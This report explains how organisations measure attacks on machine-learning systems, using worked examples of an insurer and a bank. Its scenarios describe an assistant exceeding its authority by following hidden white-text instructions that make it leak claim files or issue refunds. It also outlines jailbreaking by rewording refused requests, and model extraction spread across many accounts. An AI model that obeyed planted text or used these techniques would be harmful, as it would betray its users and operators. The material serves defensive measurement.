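# Risk and performance indicators for attacks on machine-learning systems

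## What risk and performance indicators are, and which attacks they track

Organisations that run machine-learning systems track attacks on them by measuring how many incidents occurred, what share of attacks a detector caught, how often hired testers broke in, and how long staff took to notice and repair the damage. Managers sort these metrics into two kinds. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a metric chosen to give early warning that exposure to a risk is rising, with a threshold that triggers action. A key performance indicator (KPI) shows how well a process, such as incident response, meets its target. Both terms come from business management.

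Suppose an insurer runs a language-model assistant that reads customers' emails and looks up their claims. One Monday, an email arrives with an instruction hidden in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to send the ten latest claim files to an outside address. The assistant sends them. A claims handler notices on Wednesday, and by Thursday morning the security team has blocked the assistant from sending email. At its next meeting, the board asks whether this danger is growing and whether the defenders are doing well.

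The two questions need different measurements. The two days before anyone noticed and the further day before the leak stopped measure how well the defenders performed. Those times would be the same whether this was the only such email the insurer ever received or the first of thousands. Whether the danger is growing depends on other things, such as how many planted instructions arrive per 10,000 emails, or how many more databases the assistant can reach than it could last year. Defenders can also improve while the danger grows, since a team may halve its response time in a quarter when attacks triple. In a quarter with few attacks, a team can look good even though it has become slower.

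### Risk and performance

Beasley, Branson and Hancock (2010) drew this distinction for company boards in *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management*. They wrote it for COSO, a private American body that publishes frameworks for risk management and internal control. Their example is a company that sells on credit and wants few unpaid bills. Its KPI is the value of debts written off in the past month, quarter or year, which the company records only after customers have failed to pay. A KRI for the same goal is the trend in the reported financial results of its 25 largest customers. A customer with shrinking profits may still pay this month's bill, which gives the company time to tighten its credit terms.

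Beasley and colleagues suggest finding a KRI by working backwards from a past loss to the event just before it, and then to the root cause. The closer the indicator is to the root cause, the more time managers have to act. For the insurer, the loss is the leaked claim files. The event just before it might be the assistant following a planted instruction, which can also happen without a leak if a filter stops the outgoing email. Closer to the root cause are the number of strangers whose text the assistant reads and the number of actions it can take without a person's approval. Those numbers go up when an engineer connects the assistant to a new tool, before any attacker has tried anything.

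An indicator close to the root cause gives earlier warning, but it is a less certain sign of trouble. In another of their examples, a chain of buffet restaurants watches petrol prices, because families who spend more on fuel eat out less. But petrol prices can rise in a month when the restaurants stay full. Likewise, an assistant with more tools is more exposed to attack, but it may go a year without a serious one.

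The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the terms more loosely. Its *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (SP 800-55v1; Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) treats KRIs and KPIs as two examples of metrics and adds that many useful metrics are neither. It describes a KPI as a measure of progress toward intended results and a KRI as "a metric used to measure risk". Because that definition doesn't mention early warning, last year's total of leaked files could count as a KRI under it, though not under COSO's.

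A later NIST report, IR 8286C revision 1, goes further and lets one metric be both. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight*, write of KPIs, "especially those metrics that represent KRIs". In one of their worked examples, an organisation that holds health records will tolerate at most 5 failed logins per user per hour, and 30 across all users. Its KPI is the number of failed logins in an hour. The same count serves as a KRI once the organisation attaches limits to it: 4 failures for one user, or 25 across all users, is a warning that the tolerance is near. So the label belongs to the use of a number, and it makes little sense to argue over whether failed logins "are" a KRI or a KPI without knowing who reads the figure and what they do when it moves. (How an organisation picks the limits is a separate problem,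 and a harder one.)

### Leading and lagging

Practitioners also call these metrics leading or lagging. Schroeder and colleagues define a leading indicator as one that tracks events or behaviour that come before incidents, and a lagging indicator as one that tracks outcomes. By these definitions, the customers' financial results are a leading indicator and the write-offs are a lagging one.

Quinn and colleagues use "leading" and "lagging" differently. In their login example, the leading KRI is 4 failures by one user, just under the tolerance of 5, and the lagging KRI is 6, just over it. The second is lagging because it comes after the organisation has passed its own limit, even if nobody has broken in. Under the 2024 definition, failed logins would be a leading indicator at any level, since they tend to come before an intrusion. The distinction also determines how Quinn and colleagues report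 a risk. One that crosses the leading limit can wait for the regular report, while one that crosses the lagging limit calls for a separate message to those responsible. Comparing two organisations' dashboards therefore requires knowing which definitions each uses.

The number of security incidents is hard to classify. Risk reports often list it as a KRI because it can help predict future incidents, although, like write-offs, it measures past events. If the same weakness and the same attackers are still around, last quarter's count is evidence about next quarter's. A small incident can also precede a large one. If the assistant obeyed a stranger ten times and a filter caught the result each time, those cases show what could get through when the filter fails. Incidents at other insurers may also be a warning for an insurer that has had none.

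But a rising incident count is hard to interpret. When a KRI moves, Quinn and colleagues advise checking whether the risk has become more likely or its consequences worse, whether a new risk has appeared, and whether safeguards are failing. An incident count can also rise because the team has become better at noticing incidents, and a board that treats the count purely as a risk indicator could mistake that improvement for greater risk.

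### The attacks and the traces they leave

NIST's (2025) taxonomy classifies attacks on machine learning by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on systems that predict or classify. For systems that generate text or images, it adds supply-chain attacks, prompt injection, misuse and attacks on agents, which are models that act through tools. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft edition that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The draft uses the term "super intelligence (SI)" systems where the 2025 edition used AI systems.

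The choice of indicators depends largely on where each attack leaves a trace, because an organization can't count attacks that would appear only in logs it doesn't keep.

Some attackers alter an input so that the model gives a wrong answer but a person sees nothing odd, for instance by changing a few pixels in a photograph of a damaged car. NIST calls this evasion. It leaves a record of the input and the wrong answer, neither of which looks like an attack on its own. An attacker who finds the right alteration by trial and error on the live system also leaves a run of nearly identical queries, but one who first works it out on a separate, similar model may need only a single query.

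The attack on the insurer was a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the material a language model reads make it act against its user or operator. The evidence is partly in the email that carried the instructions and partly in the action that no user asked for. A company that logs only the conversations between staff and the assistant will miss both.

In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who persuades the model to break its developer's rules, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. The evidence is in the conversation, which often shows a few refusals, then reworded requests, then an answer the model should have withheld. The developer can't see the conversation if the attacker has downloaded the model and runs it on their own computer. The line between jailbreaking and prompt injection is unclear because NIST's taxonomy includes "direct" prompt injection,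 in which the attacker types the instructions themselves, so two teams can classify the same conversation differently.

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. The evidence is in the data set and in the records of where each item came from, and it may be there months before anyone uses the model. Live traffic may look normal until an input triggers the planted behaviour.

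Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries. Each query can be harmless on its own, so the evidence is a pattern across queries, either unusual volume or an unusually even spread over topics. Attackers can weaken that pattern by dividing the queries among hundreds of accounts.

An attacker who steals a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produced, gets the model itself rather than an imitation. He can steal them without querying the model, so the theft doesn't appear in its logs of questions and answers. It does leave a record of access to the storage system, and perhaps a very large outgoing transfer.

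The last kind of attack is ordinary intrusion into the surrounding software, through a stolen password, an unpatched library or an access key left in public code. These intrusions leave the usual traces in login and server records. They are easy to omit from an "AI security" dashboard because they aren't specific to AI, but they are a likely route to poisoned data and stolen weights, so a dashboard without them is incomplete.

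### Attempt, alert, incident, compromise

Much confusion about attack figures comes from using one word, usually "attacks", for four different things. An attempt is one try at attacking a system, whether or not it succeeds or anyone notices. An alert is a signal from a detector that an attack may be happening. An incident is an event that the organisation has judged to meet its written definition of a security incident. A compromise is an attack that achieved the attacker's intended effect on the AI system or its data.

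This example uses invented figures for one quarter at the insurer and assumes an observer who sees everything. The assistant reads 200,000 emails, and attackers have planted instructions in 400 of them, so there are 400 attempts. The detector flags 300 of these and 900 harmless emails, so the team receives 1,200 alerts. Analysts review these and decide that 12 meet the company's definition of an incident, which is that the assistant began to carry out an outsider's instruction. In 3 of the 12, claim files left the company. The assistant also sent out files in response to 2 of the 100 planted emails that the detector missed, so the board hears about three of the five compromises.

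The four counts don't form a funnel in which each is a subset of the last. Nine hundred of the alerts match no attempt, 9 of the incidents involve no compromise, and 2 of the compromises never became incidents because nobody knew of them. The incident count also depends on how the insurer defines an incident in its policy document. If the insurer changed the definition to cover every planted instruction that an analyst confirms, the count could rise from 12 to 300 with no change in what the attackers did.

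Counting attempted attacks produces large, precise-looking figures that may have little to do with what the organisation wants to protect. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of a public website that has to stay available. The average number of port scans per day (automated probes for a way in) might be accurate and informative but still be the wrong measure for that goal.

The meaning of "incident" is unsettled for AI systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, treats attacks on these systems as incidents alongside harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This broad definition suits responders, who may not know at first which of these they are facing. It is less suitable for measurement, because the total can rise when a model malfunctions more often, with no attacker involved. NIST plans to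 update its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, which may narrow the differences between organisations.

### What NIST suggests measuring

NIST has a list of security metrics specifically for AI in the Playbook, a set of suggestions that accompanies its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). In the Playbook's *Measure* section, item MEASURE 2.7 covers security and resilience. It advises organisations to track security tests and metrics, and gives five examples: red-teaming activities (staged attacks by testers), the "frequency and rate of anomalous events", system down-time, incident response times, and time-to-bypass. The list may change, because according to a notice at the top of the page, NIST is updating version 1.0 of the framework and will update the Playbook after that.

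The list is a reasonable starting point, but nobody could calculate anything from it. NIST gives no formulas or units there, and does not say whether an "anomalous event" is an alert, an incident or something broader. Time-to-bypass presumably means how long a tester needs to get past a safeguard. "Red-teaming activities" could mean the number of exercises, which would show how much testing the organisation does but little else. Elsewhere under the same item, NIST asks for the results of such exercises and the range of conditions they covered, and suggests using them to compare a system's claimed performance with its actual performance. The examples include no measure of how well a detector works, and a count of anomalous events means little without one.

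NIST comes closest to a KRI in COSO's sense when it says, after its five examples, that risk indicators may include the failure of third parties to provide relevant security information. For an insurer that rents its model, a supplier that stops answering security questions is a warning that can come well before an attack. NIST also advises organisations to write down which risks they will not measure, and why. The insurer might list weight theft, since the supplier holds the weights.

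The table sorts the main families of indicators by question, with the nearest item from MEASURE 2.7.

| Family of indicators | Question | Nearest item in MEASURE 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that invite attack | Is the system becoming easier or more rewarding to attack? | Third parties that fail to provide security information |
| Counts and rates of attempts, alerts, incidents and compromises | How often does each occur, for a given amount of use? | Frequency and rate of anomalous events |
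| Detection rates and false alarms | What share of real attacks does the detector flag, and how many harmless inputs? | None |
| Attack success rates in tests | How often does a tester with stated means and a stated number of tries succeed? | Red-teaming activities, time-to-bypass |
| Times to detect, contain and recover | How long does an attacker have, and how long does the repair take? | Incident response times, system down-time |

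## How an indicator is defined and given a threshold

An item such as "frequency of anomalous events" becomes a number only after an organisation decides what to count, over how much use, who counts it and which value requires action. Suppose a bank has a language-model assistant that handles 1,000,000 sessions a month, where a session is one conversation from start to finish. The assistant can read customers' messages to the bank, including attachments, and issue refunds. In 800,000 of the sessions it only answers a question. In the other 200,000 it uses at least one tool, meaning it opens a message or issues a refund.

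A customer forwards an invoice from a fraudulent shop and asks the assistant whether it is genuine. The foot of the invoice contains an instruction in white text to refund £240 to the shop's account, and the assistant does so.

### From a log entry to a decision

The bank's log entry for this session contains the time, the model version, the invoice's identifier, the amount and destination of the refund, and the fact that no person approved it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends logging this kind of detail in addition to prompts and answers. Without the invoice's identifier, an analyst could see that the assistant had paid the shop but would have to guess why.

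ISO/IEC 27004, an international standard on measuring information security, describes the steps between such an entry and a decision. The first edition, ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Information security management — Measurement* (2009), starts from an information need, which is something a manager has to know to act. The bank needs to know whether planted text is making the assistant misuse its tools more often than before. To find out, it looks at whether each session used a tool and whether it ended in a compromise. These are attributes of the session, meaning properties that a person or a machine can tell apart.

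A base measure is an attribute and a method for quantifying it. One base measure here is the number of sessions that used a tool, 200,000 for the month, and another is the number of sessions that ended in a compromise, which is 4. ISO distinguishes objective methods, which follow numerical rules, from subjective ones, which involve human judgement. A script can count tool calls, but an analyst has to judge whether the refund came from the hidden text or from something the customer asked for, so the count of compromises, which is the number the bank cares about, is less certain.

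A derived measure combines two or more base measures. Here, dividing 4 compromises by 200,000 sessions that used a tool gives a rate of 2.0 per 100,000. That rate becomes an indicator when the bank applies what ISO calls an analytical model, a calculation that combines measures with decision criteria such as thresholds or targets. The bank's model compares this month's compromises with the usual number and with a limit. Someone then has to interpret the result, for example by concluding that 4 compromises are normal for this bank and call for no action beyond the individual cases.

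ISO has since withdrawn the 2009 edition. In the second edition, ISO (2016) moved the measurement model to an annex but kept its theoretical basis. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27004*, a commentary on the standard, describes the first edition as academic in style and the second as more practical. It also warns readers not to adopt the second edition's 35 example metrics unless they meet a need the organisation has. A third edition is in preparation, and comments on the draft close on 15 September 2026, according to *Information technology* (DIN, 2026), a listing by Germany's standards body. The older vocabulary is still useful for locating the source of a disagreement. Two teams that report different compromise rates may have judged cases differently, used different kinds of session as the denominator, or set different limits.

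### The written record

Schroeder and colleagues recommend documenting every measure in a standard format, so that other people can repeat the calculation later. They suggest twelve fields as a starting point. The bank's record for its compromise rate might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unique ID | PI-01 |
| Goal | The bank pays out money and releases data only when someone entitled to ask has asked. Text inside a message or attachment should never cause the assistant to do either. |
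| Scope | All live sessions that used a tool. This leaves out staff tests, exercises by hired testers, and users who talk the assistant into a refund themselves. |
| Measure | Number of confirmed prompt-injection compromises per 100,000 sessions that used a tool |
| Type | Effectiveness |
| Formula | 100,000 × C ÷ T. C is the number of sessions in which planted text caused a refund or a release of data that nobody entitled had requested. T is the number of live sessions with at least one completed tool call. |
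| Target | A yearly average of 2.0 or less this year and 1.0 or less next year. Alarm at 9 compromises in a month. |
| Implementation evidence | For each case, the planted text, the tool call and the written reasons of two analysts. For T, the tool log, which staff check against the refund ledger. Causes to look for first: a disabled filter, a new tool, a new model version. |
| Time-based reference | The month in which the compromise began. Staff collect data daily, calculate the rate on the fifth working day of the next month, and revise it for six months as late discoveries come in. |
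| Responsible parties | Owner: the team that runs the assistant. Collector: the security team. Customer: the risk committee. |
| Data source | Session log, tool log, refund ledger, incident register |
| Reporting format | Line chart of the past 24 months, with C and T under each point |

Some of these entries can change the figure as much as the attackers can. If the bank divided by all its sessions, the rate would be 0.4 per 100,000. If it then put the assistant on its home page and gained another million sessions of small talk, the rate would fall to 0.2, although customers' money would be no safer. Sessions that used a tool are a better denominator because planted text could have caused a refund only in those sessions.

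Schroeder and colleagues advise that, where possible, different people should collect and own the data. If the team that runs the assistant also decided which suspected compromises to confirm, it could improve its own figure by rejecting more of the doubtful cases. Schroeder and colleagues also consider data suspect when the main source is an incident database to which only a few departments report. At the bank, a register that only the fraud team fills in would contain refunds but probably few data leaks. Even a well-kept register omits compromises that nobody found.

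The twelve fields don't include the action to take when the number crosses its threshold, which Schroeder and colleagues leave to the report that accompanies the measure. This is a serious omission for a KRI, because a threshold gives no protection if crossing it doesn't lead to action. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) lists action plans among the things a monitoring plan needs, along with metrics and their acceptable thresholds. The bank could add a thirteenth row stating that at 9 compromises, the head of payments requires a person's approval for every refund until the security team has found the cause.

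The "type" row refers to four kinds of measure in the same NIST guide:

- Implementation measures track progress in putting safeguards in place, such as the share of the assistant's tools that have a spending limit.
- Effectiveness measures track how well the safeguards work, which is why the compromise rate belongs here.
- Efficiency measures are about timeliness, such as the hours between a compromise and the moment the bank stops further refunds.
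- Impact measures cover costs and other effects on the organisation's mission, such as the money that went to attackers, or fines.

An organisation that has only just installed its safeguards will mostly have implementation measures. These can reach 100% without making anyone safer, for instance if every tool has a spending limit but the limits are too high to matter.

### Choosing the alarm level

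The alarm is set at 9 to allow for chance variation. The monthly count will vary even if neither the attackers nor the safeguards change. Schroeder and colleagues suggest establishing an average and then setting an acceptable range around it using the standard deviation, a measure of how far values usually are from the average. For events that are rare and independent of each other, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k events as λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!, where λ is the average. The standard deviation is the square root of λ. With an average of 4, the standard deviation is 2, so two standard deviations above the average is 8, and the first count outside that range is 9.

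The table shows what the bank gets from different alarm levels if it knows that its long-run average is 4 compromises a month.

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm in a month if the true average doubles to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 11% | 9 months | 69% |
| 8 or more | 5% | 20 months | 55% |
| 9 or more | 2% | 47 months | 41% |
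| 10 or more | 0.8% | 10 years | 28% |

An alarm at 9 therefore goes off by chance in about 2% of months. The high threshold also delays detection, so if attacks really double, the bank will wait about two and a half months on average for its first alarm. A bank that can investigate cheaply should probably accept more false alarms and choose 7 or 8. If a bank uses ten independent indicators, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, at least one will go off by chance in nearly one month out of five, and staff may learn to ignore the alarms.

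The alarm level also depends on traffic. If the number of sessions that use a tool doubles to 400,000 and the rate stays at 2.0 per 100,000, the bank should expect 8 compromises a month. An alarm still set at 9 would go off in 41% of months, even though the assistant was no easier to attack. Setting the alarm as a rate doesn't quite solve this. Nine compromises in 200,000 sessions is a rate of 4.5 per 100,000. At that rate, 400,000 sessions would have 18 compromises, which chance alone would produce in only about 0.2% of months. To keep the false-alarm rate near 2%, the bank would have to set the alarm at 15 compromises, or a rate of 3.75.

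The weakest assumption here is that compromises are independent, since an attacker who finds a trick that works will usually repeat it. If the 4 compromises a month come from an average of two attackers who each succeed twice, the average is the same but the chance of 9 or more rises from 2% to 5%. Larger campaigns make the count vary even more. One remedy is to count campaigns as well as compromises, if analysts can tell which compromises belong to the same campaign.

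This assumes that the bank knows its average. A bank that launched its assistant two months ago may have only a single monthly count of 4 compromises, which a true average anywhere from about 1 to about 10 could plausibly have produced. If the next month brings 9, the total is 13. If the true rate and the traffic were the same in both months, each of the 13 was equally likely to fall in either month, and a split of 9 to 4 or a more uneven one, in either direction, would occur about 27% of the time. This is a two-sided p of 0.27, which is weak evidence of a rise. The second month would need at least 13 compromises for p to fall below the conventional 0.05.

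More history soon makes the comparison more reliable. After a year with 48 compromises in total, the chance of 9 or more in the thirteenth month, if nothing has changed, is about 3%, close to the 2% for a known average. Until it has a year of data, the bank should treat a jump from 4 to 9 as a reason to read the nine case files, which it should do anyway, and be cautious about telling the board that attacks are increasing.

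Thresholds on test results have the same problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes that developers test each new version of an agent and block its release if the share of test scenarios ending in a forbidden action rises by more than 2 percentage points. It mentions 100 trials as a possible number for each type of attack. But if an agent's underlying failure rate stays at 10%, chance alone will push the second of two 100-trial runs over the 2-point limit in more than a quarter of cases. The survey also calls for confidence intervals, without which the rule is hard to use with 100 trials.

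### Risk tolerance and pairs of thresholds

An alarm at 9 doesn't establish whether 4 compromises a month were acceptable. To decide that, the bank needs a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk it commits not to exceed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) connects the tolerance to a KRI and a KCI, where the KCI is a metric that stands for how well a safeguard works. The connection is made through if-then rules, which state that if the KRI reaches a certain level, the KCI has to reach a corresponding one. Once an organisation has fixed any two of the tolerance, the KRI level and the KCI level, the third follows.

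The bank's expected monthly loss is the number of attempts (the KRI), times the share that succeed (the KCI), times the average loss from a success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for harm that people do with AI. If the bank will tolerate an average loss of £3,000 a month and a compromise costs it £250 on average, it can tolerate 12 compromises a month. With 400 attempts a month, up to 3% of them may succeed. With 1,200 attempts the limit is 1%, and with 2,400 it is 0.5%. If the bank currently faces 400 attempts a month and 4 succeed, its success share is 1%, so its safeguards are good enough until attempts triple.

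Tracking attempts and success share separately helps show why the compromise rate has changed. A rise from 2.0 to 4.0 could mean that attackers are trying twice as often or that a filter has got worse, and the two call for different responses. Tracking both also helps the bank plan ahead, because it can calculate at 400 attempts the success share it will need at 1,200. If it can't get the share that low, it has to reduce something else, perhaps the average loss, by lowering the maximum refund. The calculations depend on an estimate of attempts that includes undetected ones, and on an average loss that one very large theft could show to be far too low.

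Campos and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, wrote for developers of the most capable models, where the stakes are higher and the risk estimates are much less certain. Their most important KRI is the model's capabilities. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have security level 3, on a scale of protection against model theft, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Other KCIs could measure how easily users get around a model's rules, such as the number of jailbroken interactions a month. A developer that can't meet the required KCI threshold must pause development until it can.

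They would prefer a risk tolerance expressed as probability times severity over a period of time. Where nobody can quantify severity, they accept a scenario with a probability, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

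The difficult step is converting a test score into a probability of disaster. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for example, which tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by 10 percentage points. They concede in a footnote that such links remain hard to establish. The bank can compare its expected loss with its refund ledger every month and correct the model, but a developer has no comparable record of catastrophes, so its pair of thresholds is only as accurate as the experts' guesses.

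Few developers have set numerical thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the published safety policies of 12 AI companies for such pairs. None had a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and none expressed its risk tolerance as probability times severity. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical KRI thresholds, with phrases like "meaningful uplift" instead of numbers. OpenAI did set a numerical threshold, which is a full generation of model improvement achieved in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. Several of the scorers helped devise the scheme they scored against, so a low total partly reflects distance from SaferAI's own proposal. Readers can check the lack of numbers directly against the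 policies.

### Attempts at a single risk value

The bank can get a single figure by multiplication because every refund has a monetary value. Researchers who tried to calculate risk for machine-learning models in general had no such common unit.

In *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues defined risk as in decision theory, as the average loss over everything that may happen. They divided the conditions a model may meet into scenarios, estimated the average loss in each by testing the model on sample inputs, and called each result a key risk indicator (KRI). The overall risk is the weighted sum of the KRIs, with weights that add up to 1 and reflect how likely each scenario is. They tried this on 20 image classifiers, with altered brightness and contrast, shadows, rotation, random noise, artificial rain and fog, and three kinds of deliberate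 attack. The loss was the probability that the altered image changed the model's answer.

Keeping the KRIs separate revealed a difference that a single score would have hidden. Adding noise to the training images made the classifiers more robust to random noise and to attacks by similar amounts, whereas a change in the training objective helped significantly only against attacks. The overall score is less convincing because, in Schwerdtner and colleagues' case study, it is simply the mean of all the KRIs. An attack that fools a model 80% of the time adds 0.08 percentage points to the total risk if it affects 0.1% of images, but 20 points if it is one of four equally weighted scenarios. The weight for attacks is also hard to estimate from past data because attackers may well concentrate on whatever works, whereas rain doesn't become more frequent when a model handles it badly. These KRIs also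 had no thresholds, so they are closer to test results than to early warnings.

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, directly followed the 2016 version of the ISO chain. They took most of their attributes for the attacker's side from *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020), which classified attacks by the attacker's knowledge and goal, the time spent, and how specific a wrong answer the attacker wants. Schröder and Breier added computing resources and measured everything for one data-poisoning attack on a classifier of German road signs. The attack altered half of the training images and reduced the accuracy of the model, which had no defences, from 0.94 to 0.06.

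They ended up with four values:

- damage of 4.62
- 21 attack steps
- 1,037 seconds
- computing power of 9% of a processor and about 8,138 megabytes of graphics memory

Schröder and Breier wanted a single value for risk but found no consistent way to put steps, seconds and megabytes on one scale. ISO's model allows weights in a derived measure, but someone has to justify them, and it isn't obvious how many seconds should count as one step. Schröder and Breier rated the risk as critical on a European standards body's three-level scale, but acknowledged that they had no comparable data from other attacks.

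The individual values also need care. The time includes training the network, so a faster computer would make the same attack look easier. The damage value is supposed to be the sum of four performance scores, each subtracted from 1. The published scores after the attack were 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, which gives 3.89, and the sum can never exceed 4. The published formula therefore doesn't produce the reported 4.62. A reader can find such discrepancies when a record includes the formula and its evidence.

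*FRAME* (2025), a newer method, calculates a single risk score for each possible attack on a system from its feasibility, impact and success rate. It scores feasibility from answers to a questionnaire. Using scores avoids the problem of units, but it makes the assessment what Schroeder and colleagues call semi-quantitative in the NIST guide. The numbers in such an assessment lose their meaning outside it, and Schroeder and colleagues don't count them as measures. The scores may help a bank decide which attack to deal with first, but the bank can't compare them with a tolerance of £3,000 a month.

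*SoK* keeps its indicators separate and calculates most of them from an agent's logs. One is the share of an agent's actions that its role doesn't permit. Another is the smallest number of steps between an untrusted input and a privileged action, which can be calculated without any attacks. At the bank, this distance is 2, from the message to the model and from the model to the refund tool. A mandatory approval between the model and the tool would raise it to 3. This indicator is close to a KRI in COSO's sense, but it counts every step equally by default, so an approval that staff click through without reading adds as much distance as one they take seriously.

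## Counting attacks, incidents and compromises

The bank's written record specifies how to count one kind of compromise. Counting everything that happened to the assistant in a month requires more rules, and two careful teams can choose rules that make one team's total thousands of times larger than the other's.

### One month, two totals

Suppose the bank's fraud team and security team both report on October. The fraud team counts campaigns in which an attacker got money or data out of the assistant, and dates each campaign by the month it began. The security team counts every event it had to record about the assistant's security or reliability, with one event per message or prompt, and dates each event by the month staff found it.

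| What happened | Fraud team | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text caused 4 refunds, 3 through one shop's invoice and 1 through another's | 2 | 4 |
| Hidden text made the assistant order 6 refunds, which a clerk happened to notice and cancel | 0 | 6 |
| The assistant ignored hidden instructions in 390 other messages | 0 | 390 |
| One man typed 5,000 prompts over a weekend to talk the assistant into a refund, and failed | 0 | 5,000 |
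| A university researcher demonstrated a new trick on her own account | 0 | 1 |
| Staff discovered 2 refunds that hidden text had caused in September | 0 | 2 |
| The assistant paid 3 refunds twice because of a software fault | 0 | 3 |
| **Total for October** | **2** | **5,406** |

Nearly all of the gap comes from one man, who sent 5,000 prompts over a weekend. If the security team counted them as a single event, its total would fall to 407. The larger total is also a poor guide to trends. If he doesn't come back in November, successful refunds double to 8 and everything else stays the same, the security team will report 410 events, a fall of 92%, even though thieves got twice as many refunds.

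The teams would also use different denominators. The fraud team would divide by the 200,000 sessions that used a tool and report 1.0 per 100,000. The security team would divide by all 1,000,000 sessions, because its events can happen in any session, and report 541 per 100,000.

The number of compromises is useful for judging losses, and the number of attempts is useful for planning how many analysts to hire. Calling either total "the number of attacks on our AI" is confusing. It would be clearer to report 5,400 attempts and 4 compromises, and to add that one person made 5,000 of the attempts.

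### Campaigns, near misses and demonstrations

Editors of public databases must make the same choices. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a collection of press reports, court filings and other public documents about harm from AI, has unusually detailed rules. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. An editor must be able to name a specific event, and the harm must be one that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI. Ten newspaper articles about one event are counted as ten reports of a single incident.

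A campaign can count as a single incident if the same people used the same tools on the same targets for the same purpose. An editor may also open a separate record for an event within the campaign if that event has its own date, victim or consequence, so the database's total can include both a campaign and one of its parts. However, Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a record for every post or transaction. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) had proposed another unit, the "variant", because some machine-learning systems produce many incidents. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as an existing incident and has similar causes and harm.

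The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers failures of, and attacks on, financial firms' computer systems. It makes firms add together related incidents with the same root cause, as *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out. October's four refunds are four incidents if counted by session, two by attacker, and one by root cause if the same gap in a filter let them all through. Grouping by cause is useful to engineers, because closing one gap would stop all four, but it is less suitable for a risk indicator, because the count would stay at one even if attackers used the same gap 400 times.

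Anyone counting near misses needs a rule about what prevented the harm. The AIID counts an event as a near harm if something outside the system prevented the harm, but usually not if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The 6 refunds that the clerk happened to notice would qualify, but they would probably drop out of the count if the bank made her approval a compulsory step. That suits a database of harm, but a bank that wants early warning should keep counting them.

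The databases differ most in how they treat researchers' demonstrations. AIID editors normally exclude a demonstration that hurt nobody and file it as an "issue". The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also collects hazards, which OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm. In October 2025, researchers at the security company NeuralTrust found that text resembling a web address could pass as a trusted command in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The monitor lists this finding as OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025), but under the AIID's rules it would normally be an issue. Both approaches are valid, but adding their totals together would mix attacks with warnings about possible attacks.

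### Dates and severity grades

A compromise has at least three dates: when it began, when the organisation discovered it and when the public heard of it. AIID editors use the date of the harmful event if they can establish it, and the publication date of the main report only as a last resort. Records also enter the database on a separate date, so counting new entries gives a misleading picture of when incidents happened.

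In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026. Fewer than 60 of them are dated within those three months, and some go back to 2020. One cluster was included because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo and then searched older local coverage. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

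The OECD's monitor, by contrast, may count a long-running story more than once. Its software adds new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. For example, an attack could count twice if it returns to the news when a court case opens.

The bank mainly has to choose between counting compromises by start date and by discovery date. If staff installed a better detector in October and found compromises from the past year, a count by discovery date would put them all in October. A count by start date would spread them over the year, but the bank would have to correct figures that its board had already seen. The record for PI-01 uses the start date and allows six months for corrections, which seems better for following a trend. The discovery date is more useful for measuring how busy the analysts were.

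Organisations grade severity so that a £240 refund doesn't count as much as a stolen customer database, but it is hard to get two people to give the same grade. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports on the same 10 AIID incidents and rated each incident for 10 types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random scoring would produce. The sample is small, but agreement that low is a reason to be cautious about charts of "severe incidents per quarter".

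The MIT team uses a language model to grade the whole AIID, because there are too many incidents for people to read. Several of the models it tested met the low standard of matching the reviewers' final, agreed grades at least as well as the reviewers had originally matched each other.

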